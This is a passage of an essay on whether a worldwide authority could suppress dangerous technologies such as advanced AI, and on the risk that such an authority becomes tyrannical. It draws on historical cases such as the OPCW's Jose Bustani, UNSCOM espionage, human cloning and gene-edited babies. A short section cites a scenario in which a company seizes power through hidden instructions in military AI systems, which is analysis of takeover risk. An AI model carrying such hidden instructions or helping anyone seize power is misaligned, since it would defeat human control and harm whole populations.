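A worldwide ban's chances depend heavily on whether anyone has adopted the technology yet. If nobody has, states have no rival's advantage to match, only the fear that a rival is working in secret, and inspections can reduce that fear. After the first successful breach, the pressure to abandon the ban grows much stronger, because each state that still complies may be falling behind. Competition therefore makes a ban fragile, but rivals may still be able to agree to one and keep it for years.

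### Cardwell's law in a world without rivals

Rivalry also matters because people inside a society often try to block new technologies. In the 1970s the historian Donald Cardwell observed that no nation had stayed highly inventive for more than a historically short period. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and attributed it to vested interests.

A new technique makes some people's skills and equipment less valuable. If these people can't win in the market, they may turn to guild rules, licensing, legislation or violence. Those who profit from the new technique have a reason to resist the next one. Over time a society accumulates groups that benefit from keeping things as they are, and invention slows.

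Competition between states counteracts resistance to new technology. An inventor who meets resistance in one country can move to another, and a ruler who protects old industries may see neighbouring states become richer and better armed. In Mokyr's account, this allowed Europe as a whole to stay inventive for centuries even though no single part of it did.

Competition between states supports the sceptics, because a national ban harms the country that imposes it and someone elsewhere picks up the work. But if one authority governed the whole world, a blocked inventor would have nowhere to go, and no rival would punish the authority for its mistake. Mokyr draws a similar contrast between Europe and imperial China, where a decision by one court could halt a line of work across a vast territory. Sceptics who rely on rivalry are therefore predicting that states will keep competing, and their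 argument doesn't show that no conceivable authority could suppress a technology.

The kinds of authority that governments are considering probably could not hold a technology back for long. States that joined an AI treaty would still compete for trade and military power, and each would watch for signs that the others were cheating. Only something close to a world government could remove the pressure to compete, and even then its regions and factions might compete with each other.

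However, bans that succeed through Mokyr's mechanism may not target the most dangerous technologies, because vested interests block the ones that threaten well-organised groups. A world authority open to such lobbying might suppress a cheap medicine that would ruin an industry, while allowing a dangerous weapon whose makers had political influence.

### Whether the sceptics' claim can be tested

Luke Drago, an entrepreneur, thinks the Mechanize essay is closer to faith than to history, and in *Technocalvinism* he compares it to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He disputes the claim that inventions follow quickly once they are possible, pointing out that people in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but not on carts. The Maya built wide, paved causeways, and people could have pushed barrows along them even without draught animals.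 Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders forgot how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

These examples are strong evidence against a fixed timetable but weaker evidence that an authority can enforce a ban, because nobody had banned the wheel or concrete. The wheel's absence also fits Dafoe's account fairly well, since Mesoamerica had no contact with societies that used carts until the Spanish arrived.

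Drago also objects that the Mechanize claim is unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, a determinist can always say that it wasn't important enough, or that they will develop it later. Barnett and colleagues make similar arguments about their two hardest cases. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity could replace it, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to provide a competitive advantage, so we can learn little from the single generation since it became feasible.

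Both explanations are plausible, and they can be tested fairly by judging in advance how large a technology's advantage is, how soon it will come, and whether there are good substitutes. If the sceptics are right, bans will fail soonest when the advantage is large and quick and nothing else provides it. By this standard, nuclear weapons are a much better test than nuclear power, as Barnett and colleagues themselves say.

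The encryption example fits the prediction but doesn't isolate the cause. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition and promoting a chip with a back door for the government. These efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. The software was very useful, but it was also almost free to copy, and foreigners could write it without American help. The failure shows that one country can't easily contain a piece of software. It is much weaker evidence about whether many countries could enforce a ban on a technology that needs scarce hardware.

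Governments may also be able to help create a substitute. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which for a long time couldn't compete with fossil fuels. Subsidies and private investment sustained it until it could. An authority that subsidized safer alternatives could reduce the temptation to break its ban, and so might need fewer inspectors.

Dafoe is more doubtful that people can steer technology like this. Someone would have to find two viable paths and predict where each leads, and both tasks are hard. Dafoe also suspects that history would often have ended up on the same path anyway, because it was cheaper or worked better. In AI, Dafoe suggests that without safety researchers, training models on human feedback might have arrived about two years later, when the market demanded it. Drago, by contrast, thinks that choices such as founding OpenAI with donations brought general AI decades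 closer. Drago's evidence is that experts have moved their forecasts much earlier since 2020, but that shows only that experts changed their minds, which they might have done without those choices.

Drago also argues, less convincingly, that people who truly thought an outcome inevitable wouldn't need to work for it, yet Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers. Mechanize might want the outcome sooner, or want to profit from it. A more serious problem with Mechanize's essay is that it moves from the choices of one company to those of humanity. If Mechanize closed tomorrow, other companies might well do the same work, but that doesn't tell us what would happen if an authority could stop them too.

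### How long a ban needs to last

These arguments make it very unlikely that a divided world could permanently suppress a technology with large, quick benefits and no substitute, but they don't rule out suppression for years or decades. Almost any ban will fail eventually if it has some chance of failing every year, so the size of that chance matters much more than whether it is above zero.

The table shows the chance that a ban survives, if its risk of collapse is the same every year.

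| Annual risk of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 50 years | Survives 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost never |

A 2% annual risk is tolerable if the goal is a ten-year delay, but it makes a permanent ban hopeless. The risk probably wouldn't stay constant, though. It would rise if the forbidden technology kept getting cheaper, and the table's figures for later years would then be too optimistic.

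A delay helps most when people can use it to prepare. Dafoe gives the example of the seatbelt, which engineers could in principle have invented before the car. A ban that eventually collapses may still have succeeded if it gave people time to develop protection against a dangerous technology.

Delay also has a downside. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to produce medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and people who die during a pause would never receive them. Supporters of a pause would reply that a disaster could kill those people sooner. Whether delay would do more good than harm depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much safer the extra years would make it, so neither side can settle the question by arguing about inevitability.

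A delay could also make a technology more dangerous when it arrives. If chips keep improving while a ban stops anyone from using them to train advanced AI, developers could make a sudden leap when the ban ends. And if careful laboratories stop while reckless ones continue in secret, the technology may arrive later but under the control of the reckless ones.

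## The case that such an authority would itself be dangerous

Some critics worry more that a world authority would succeed than that it would fail. They argue that a body able to stop a technology everywhere could probably stop other things too, and that nobody outside its reach would be left to resist it.

### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant made the classic version of this objection in 1795. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he concedes that independent neighbouring states are always close to war, but still prefers them to a merger under one power. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal state would become a "soulless despotism" that stifles the growth of good and then collapses into anarchy. He hoped instead that rival states would keep the peace by balancing and competing with one another.

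Modern communications have weakened the point about distance. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), finds a stronger argument in Kant. A ruler with rivals needs a productive economy, which requires some freedom, and free people can read, argue and press for reform. A world ruler has no rivals and so has less reason to tolerate that freedom. Citizens would also be too remote from a world state's affairs to stay interested in debating them. Some scholars read Kant more narrowly. Pauline Kleingeld, for example, thinks he opposed only a world state created by violence. Fang replies that many states began in violence, and that a state's origins don't determine whether its government is despotic.

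Kant defined despotism as government by a ruler who both makes the laws and carries them out, and who can therefore change a rule whenever it is inconvenient. Even a small agency can meet this definition. The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty could both change the rules and check compliance with them, so it comes close to despotism in Kant's sense, however good its members' intentions.

Following Kant, the American philosopher John Rawls thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil wars as regions fought for their freedom. But he meant a body with all the usual powers of a central government. He left room for international organisations that could condemn states for violating human rights, impose sanctions on them and, in grave cases, intervene by force. His objection therefore applies to a body that suppresses a single technology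 only if that body tends to grow into a government.

An essay published by Democracy Without Borders objects that the tyranny argument rests on factual assumptions about politics. That is true, and since nobody has ever observed a world state, the best available evidence is what has brought down tyrannies in a world of many states.

### Why a tyranny without rivals might last

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examines how totalitarian governments, which control almost every part of life in order to remake their people, have ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China changed course after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were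 richer and happier. Economic failure doesn't explain the change, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people.

A regime can protect its officials from such comparisons by closing its borders, as North Korea has done. But it learns little from other countries, and may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would know of no better system. People living under it would also have nowhere else to go, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out.

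Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that this involves guesswork. The figures imply that he gives world government at most a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% is 5%.

Caplan expects specialised agencies to grow, and he thinks fear would help them. He argues that the risk of totalitarianism rises when large movements believe that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. His lowest figure for that risk may therefore be too low for an authority that suppressed one technology, even though such an authority would leave the number of countries unchanged. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed, but he doubts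 that people who predict doom are usually right.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and the danger is that it might become totalitarian later.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that permanent tyranny would still be hard to achieve, because a regime would have to eliminate internal resistance and social change as well as foreign competition. But Caplan speculated that future rulers might use brain scans to screen officials for loyalty, or live so long that they rarely needed successors.

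*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a regime could keep its workforce loyal by storing a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and repeatedly replacing its workers with fresh copies. The paper lists global government as one way a particular set of values could become locked in for a very long time. Such a government could form because one country or coalition became stronger than the rest of the world combined, or because the major powers agreed to it to manage rapid technological change. With no competing states, and with AI to preserve it, its constitution might last almost indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the original design of a global government would matter enormously, not that such a government must be bad.

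### The argument from error

Even a well-meaning authority will sometimes ban the wrong thing. Caplan points out that when governments try different policies side by side, people can see which ones work. If every country bans a technology, no region is left to show that the ban was a mistake.

Suppose any regulator has a 20% chance of misjudging a technology. A single world authority would then have a 20% chance of banning a harmless technology everywhere. If ten countries judged independently, the chance that all ten would ban it would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰), and a single country that allowed it could show the others that it was safe. The advantage reverses if the technology is dangerous, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The chance that at least one of the ten countries would wrongly allow it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 20% for the single authority.

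The argument from error is strong when a failed experiment harms mainly the country that tries it, and very weak when one failure could kill everyone. It applies well to most medicines and crops. For superintelligence, its strength depends on whether one failure could kill everyone, which is disputed. An authority could license a few closely supervised experiments to find out whether its ban was still necessary, but it would then control the evidence that could show the ban should end.

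### Capture, and the removal of José Bustani

An authority can also go wrong through capture, which is when a powerful state, an industry or the authority's own staff bend it to their own purposes. One sign of capture is that officials who displease an important sponsor lose their jobs. A body for worldwide suppression would be especially vulnerable to capture by states, because the few states it couldn't work without, such as the United States, could demand a great deal in return for joining.

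In 2002 the United States led a successful effort to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites under the treaty banning chemical weapons. Its member states had renewed his appointment by acclamation less than two years earlier. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), the United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale, and asked him to resign. In March it put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's Executive Council. The motion failed, with 17 votes in favour, 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the required two-thirds of all members.

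The United States then called for a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Slightly more states abstained or voted against his removal than voted for it. Bustani said that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW denied that any one state was solely responsible.

Bustani took the case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because his removal was a political decision. The judges disagreed. They held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the motives are political. They also held that letting member states dismiss the head at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They thought dismissal might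 be justified for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had. They set the decision aside and awarded him his remaining pay until May 2005, plus €50,000 in damages.

The judges ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful, but because they found for him on other grounds, they didn't decide whether the United States had threatened the budget, as he alleged. The case shows that one large contributor could get rid of the head of an inspectorate within two months, and Bustani's successors almost certainly noticed. It doesn't show that any inspection changed as a result.

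### Selective enforcement, vetoes and mission creep

Enforcement is selective when two states do the same thing and only one faces consequences. Strong states might send inspectors to their rivals and excuse their allies, or even start a preventive war over one suspected weapons programme while ignoring another. Publishing records of inspections, breaches and penalties would make selective enforcement easier to spot, so the states that benefit from it have a reason to keep those records secret.

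Strong states also tend to demand a veto before they join a body that could act against them. When vetoes paralyse such a body, inspectors usually report a breach and nothing happens. Russia, for example, has repeatedly used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria over chemical weapons. MIRI's proposed council would have a similar weakness while the United States and China were its only members, since neither could outvote the other. And if lifting a ban also required every member's agreement, one state could keep it in force long after the rest had concluded that it was a mistake.

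Mission creep, the growth of an authority's powers beyond their original purpose, can happen without anyone seeking more power. Caplan imagines a global environmental agency that starts with a single treaty and uses economic pressure to bring in states that refuse to sign. Because environmental rules affect so much of the economy, an agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

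A ban on advanced AI could expand in much the same way. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. To keep blocking the same capability, an authority would have to lower its threshold just as fast. At that rate, the threshold would be 243 times lower (3⁵) after five years, and an agency that began with a few giant data centres would have to monitor a great many ordinary ones. It would have power over far more people even though its purpose hadn't changed.

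### Secret information, and the inspectors in Iraq

Inspectors need access to places that governments and companies would rather keep private, and other people may want what the inspectors learn there. One sign of misuse is when a government that lends staff to the inspectorate starts receiving information unrelated to the inspections.

In 1991 the UN set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its long-range missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. By the mid-1990s it was using video cameras to monitor more than 300 sites, and inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

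*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These were mostly ordinary military communications that UNSCOM had no use for, and by all accounts its leaders hadn't approved the operation. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting arms control, but thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed the transmissions, and Britain intercepted the agent's report and asked the Americans about it in May 1997.

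This account relies heavily on anonymous sources. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not discuss whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* (1999).

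UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, which listened to the radios that Iraqi officials used to coordinate hiding weapons from the inspectors. TIME described a "slow slide into espionage" that began when Iraq refused to cooperate and inspectors looked for other ways to do their job. This was also mission creep, though it affected UNSCOM's methods more than its goals. Gellman concluded that Iraq was right in its long-standing accusation that the inspectors were spying, and that UNSCOM and the United States were also right that Iraqi deception made intrusive methods necessary.

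Iraq had already stopped the inspections by the time the scandal broke, after American and British air strikes in December 1998. But Gellman thought the deceptions eventually helped to destroy UNSCOM. They also gave every government that wanted to keep inspectors out a respectable reason to do so.

### Whether safeguards would help

UNSCOM had a narrow mandate, the most obvious safeguard, but this limited only UNSCOM and not the governments that lent it people and equipment. A UN panel that reviewed the inspections in March 1999 recommended employing UN staff as inspectors wherever possible and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions, as Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Using UN staff would have made the relay operation harder. But an authority with its own technicians and intelligence analysts depends less on its members,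 so it is harder for them to restrain.

A sunset clause, which ends the authority's powers on a fixed date unless members renew them, would help more with mistakes and mission creep. The authority would have to justify itself regularly, and the ban would no longer continue by default. Renewal would be a weak check, though, if members had no new evidence, so the clause would work best alongside supervised research. Developers might also stockpile chips and wait for the date. If any one member could block renewal, a state that wanted to resume work could let the ban expire.

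Judicial review came too late to save Bustani's job. The tribunal ruled about 15 months after his dismissal, and by then he wasn't asking to return. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so all its members bore the cost, including those that had voted to keep him. More importantly, Bustani could sue because he had been an employee. *Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, calls judicial review of an international organisation's political bodies a "vexed question". A laboratory closed by the authority, or a patient waiting for a forbidden treatment, would need a court with much wider powers, and the strongest states would have to obey it.

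Divided control would require several members to agree before the authority could act. Suppose five members vote on whether to shut down a project, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging it wrongly.

| Votes needed to shut a project down | Chance of closing a harmless project | Chance of closing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
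| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

If any one member can order a closure, the authority closes far too many harmless projects, and if every member has a veto, it misses far too many dangerous ones. A simple majority does much better than either. But the calculation assumes that members judge independently, and they may not if one of them pays much of the budget. Dividing control therefore requires dividing the funding too, and probably a rule that no state may vote on its own case. The most powerful states would be the least likely to accept such a rule.

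### If the technology concentrates power instead

Supporters of an authority can reasonably reply that an uncontrolled technology could concentrate power even more than an authority would, rather than leaving it divided among many states as the critics assume. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them. A ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would depend on almost nobody. A company could also use hidden instructions in military AI systems to seize power, and it would have no mandate, sunset clause or court to restrain it.

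Very fast growth could have a similar effect. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with a head start stays ahead by the same ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what happens if the growth rate itself keeps rising. In their example an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), and the leader is one unit of time ahead, so the leader is larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

That is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. The leader can become dominant without conquering anyone or breaking any rule.

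Caplan thought in 2008 that no country could keep a breakthrough to itself for long enough to dominate the world. If he was right, competition would protect people fairly well without an authority. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the number of truly independent powers could fall sharply even if nobody creates an authority. They describe how this might happen but don't estimate how likely it is, so their argument doesn't show that an authority would be the smaller danger. It also doesn't apply to technologies such as cheap germ weapons, which would give more power to small groups than to governments.

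The reply is much more persuasive for an authority that obeys its own ban. If nobody has advanced AI, the authority can't use it to make its own rule permanent. An authority that banned the technology for everyone else while developing it itself would combine both dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single group can control them. That would make tyranny harder, but it would also weaken the chokepoints that a worldwide ban relies on.

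## The case for restraint without a central authority

The dangers of a central authority would matter much less if people could hold a technology back without one. Those who think this is possible point out that most projects need help from many people, any of whom can refuse. A doctor who wants to create a gene-edited baby needs money, skilled colleagues, an ethics committee's approval, permission from whoever owns the editing tool, and a country that allows the work. Different people control these things, so there is little for anyone to take over and no single office that could grow into a government.

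Suppose five such barriers each independently stop 60% of attempts. About 1% of attempts would get past all five (0.4⁵), whereas 5% would get past a single inspectorate that stops 95%. But a doctor who can travel may find a country with only one of the barriers, where 40% of attempts would succeed. The barriers also tend to depend on the same professional opinion, so if scientists decide a technique is safe, ethics committees, funders and legislators may all relax their restrictions at about the same time.

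Shared opinion can also lead many separate bodies into the same mistake. Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, may be an example. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts estimates the loss from not running them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, plus 100,000 to a million lives. Ethics boards at separate institutions enforced a common norm against the trials without a ban from any world body, and the first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa suspects that a company that defied the norm would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived.

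When opinion about a technology differs between countries, only some of them restrain it. Italy banned nuclear power while France, next door, built plants. AI Impacts estimates that countries that resisted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, so some of them resisted despite a real incentive to build. But they didn't suppress nuclear power worldwide, and a neighbour that feared an accident in France could do little to prevent one.

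### What a central body gains and loses

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared centralised and decentralised governance using the history of treaties on trade, the environment and other matters. They define centralisation as putting an issue under a single umbrella body, even if that body only coordinates. Most of their examples of centralised bodies are therefore much weaker than an authority that could block a technology.

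One argument for centralisation is that it concentrates political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Environmental agreements number in the hundreds and sometimes conflict, as when the ozone treaty encouraged substitutes that warm the climate. A single body is also more efficient because it needs fewer duplicate staff, and poor countries and small campaign groups can't afford to send people to every meeting of a dozen separate bodies.

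Central bodies are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies can also be brittle, because lobbyists have only one target and all of a body's work fails if the body does. Many separate bodies would all have to fail at once to have the same effect. Cihon and colleagues add that dividing the work doesn't reliably prevent capture, because powerful states and companies have the resources to be represented everywhere.

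Wide membership and strict rules are also hard to combine. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later left anyway. Weak rules may still do some good in a pollution treaty, but a ban on a technology needs both strict rules and every capable state as a member if one breach could cause a disaster.

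Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever institution is most likely to give the answer one wants, and it can help or hurt. Rich countries moved the protection of patents and copyrights from a UN trade and development body to another UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines, frustrated by slow talks in one forum, started another and got a treaty banning the mines.

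Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none. They also suspect that the choice of structure sometimes matters less than the attitude of the great powers. The WTO had American support from the start, so its strength may have come partly from American power. Centralizing a new body would not by itself win it such support.

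### Cloning without a treaty

Reproductive cloning, which would create a child who is a genetic copy of someone else, shows how little a failed treaty can matter. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and governments first proposed a treaty against cloning people in 2001. Almost everyone agreed on banning that, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which the Bush administration also wanted to forbid.

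On 8 March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopting it by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, according to its *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005). The declaration opposes all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of life. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning said the declaration would make no difference to their work. In the debate, Belgium's delegate said it was essential to prohibit reproductive cloning, but complained that the text had divided states instead of bringing them together.

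More than 20 years later, nobody has substantiated a claim to have cloned a person. Many countries ban it under their own laws, but the United States has no federal law against it, so legislation can't be the whole explanation. The procedure is also dangerous. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. A doctor who attempted this with women would expect dozens of embryos to fail and would find few willing patients.

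The ban achieved less than it seems by the measure of effectiveness used for pollution treaties, because few people would have cloned a child anyway. The case still suggests that a professional taboo and a patchwork of national laws may be enough, without a treaty, when states already agree on the central point.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos in ways that descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born later. Several foreign scientists knew of the plan beforehand, and none stopped it.

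A court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice in December 2019. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that he was also banned from reproductive medicine for life. The court found that the three men lacked the proper certificates and deliberately broke national rules in pursuit of fame and wealth. He Jiankui was free by April 2022, according to The Scientist's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*.

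So China could punish the experiment without any world authority, but only after the children had been born. Punishment afterwards is a reasonable defence when each offence harms a few people and prison deters imitators, but it would be a poor defence against an engineered virus.

The remaining barriers to heritable genome editing show how many bodies can restrain a technology. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that the US Congress has for about a decade attached a rider to its annual spending bills that stops the drug regulator from considering trials that use edited embryos. It also reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses some of the best editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes. No country has a law that explicitly permits the practice, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics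 of heritable genome editing* (2026). South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on it from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected.

Companies are now testing these barriers. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled the first company to announce plans to make gene-edited babies, NPR (2025) reported. It aimed to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*. The company closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. By September, Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells, according to Stein's (2026) *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. A third company, Preventive, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates.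 At a meeting in California in 2025, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and estimated that a well-funded team could do it in 12 to 24 months.

Some of the people who maintain the norm evidently doubt that it can hold on its own. In May 2025, a few months before Tie's announcement, three organisations that represent the gene-therapy field called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium. They wanted stronger national and international prohibitions, and measures the profession could take itself, such as denying money, academic rewards and equipment to anyone who did unsanctioned work (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). That November, after news reports about companies' plans, they repeated the call and asked for "enforceable global governance" (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms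 Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson also asked for credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, Fingerlakes1.com, 2026).

Keeping the norm has required little sacrifice so far. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disorder can already have a healthy child by screening embryos. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve parents who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Editing embryos is also unsafe, because it may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can't check every cell without destroying the embryo.

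Restraint without a central authority would be much harder to sustain for enhancement. Berry told the same meeting that heritable editing is only for enhancement, since screening deals with nearly all disease. Scientists don't yet know how to edit for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University expects that if they learned how, parents who disliked the idea might still feel they had to follow their neighbours.

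Public opinion wouldn't settle who should decide. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A government could cite the same survey to justify either allowing the practice or banning it.

### Cooling the planet

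Solar geoengineering, which usually means spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, offers far larger gains. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was adequate science to justify it, with an exception for small controlled studies. The decision isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

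Most of the restraint came from scientists and campaigners. In 2021 a Swedish space company called off a balloon flight for a Harvard experiment after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people. The flight would only have tested equipment, without releasing any particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024. Opponents say nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but Korzekwa points out that this is partly because they have stopped the experiments.

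A norm that rests on scientific prestige can also weaken quickly. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, published a paper on cooling the planet with particles. Within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

Much of the benefit would go to the rest of the world, but a large country might still gain by acting alone. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest cost in Korzekwa's ranges, a country that received 1% of the benefit would get $10 billion a year, enough to pay for the whole programme. This calculation leaves out side effects and anger from neighbouring countries, which might cost far more.

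Timing weakens this case as evidence of restraint. AI Impacts estimates the value of cooling the planet in the middle of the century, when it will be hotter. The particles would cool it within months or years, so governments lose little by waiting. It is therefore unsurprising that nobody has cooled the planet yet, and more impressive that research has been suppressed.

That achievement is now eroding. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, only a few years after hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*,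 2026). In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included plans for small outdoor experiments. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge.

None of this is a decision to use sunlight reflection. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) proposes 45 research activities to find out whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly or should rule it out. A lone billionaire is unlikely to take control of the global temperature, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). If only a few governments can do it, they might be able to restrain one another without a new authority.

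Legitimacy is also a problem. The scientists and campaigners who blocked the research had no mandate from the people whom cooling might have helped, many in hot, poor countries. Those people could neither vote on the decision nor appeal it, whereas a central authority could at least have given them a hearing.

### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of several hundred thousand people who live mostly in the United States, have a more accepted way of refusing technology. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, keeps its own rules, and members reaffirm them before communion twice a year. They ask whether a device would weaken the community, and many districts have decided that members may ride in cars but not own them, or keep a telephone in a shed but not in the house.

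Amish rules on technology work. More than a century after cars became common, most Amish families still travel by horse and buggy. The rules also have an unusually good claim to legitimacy, because people join by adult baptism and may leave, and a large majority of Amish children choose to join. But members who leave after baptism often face shunning, and Amish schooling usually ends at about 14, which makes it harder to earn a living elsewhere.

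The Amish do not need inspectors, because neighbours can see a car in the yard. They can also fall behind technologically and still have defence and hospitals, because the country around them provides both. A world authority would lack these advantages, and nobody who disliked its rules could move away. The Amish also suppress technologies only among themselves, so their example is much better evidence that a community can refuse a technology than that it can protect itself from other people's use of it.

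### When the gains are large

Among the technologies that people have held back worldwide, restraint seems to weaken as the rewards grow.

| Technology | Gain from going ahead | State of the restraint in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive cloning | Small | No confirmed breach |
| Heritable gene editing | Small for disease, perhaps very large for enhancement | One known breach, and companies preparing |
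| Solar geoengineering | Very large, but mostly shared and mostly in the future | No large-scale use, but research is spreading |

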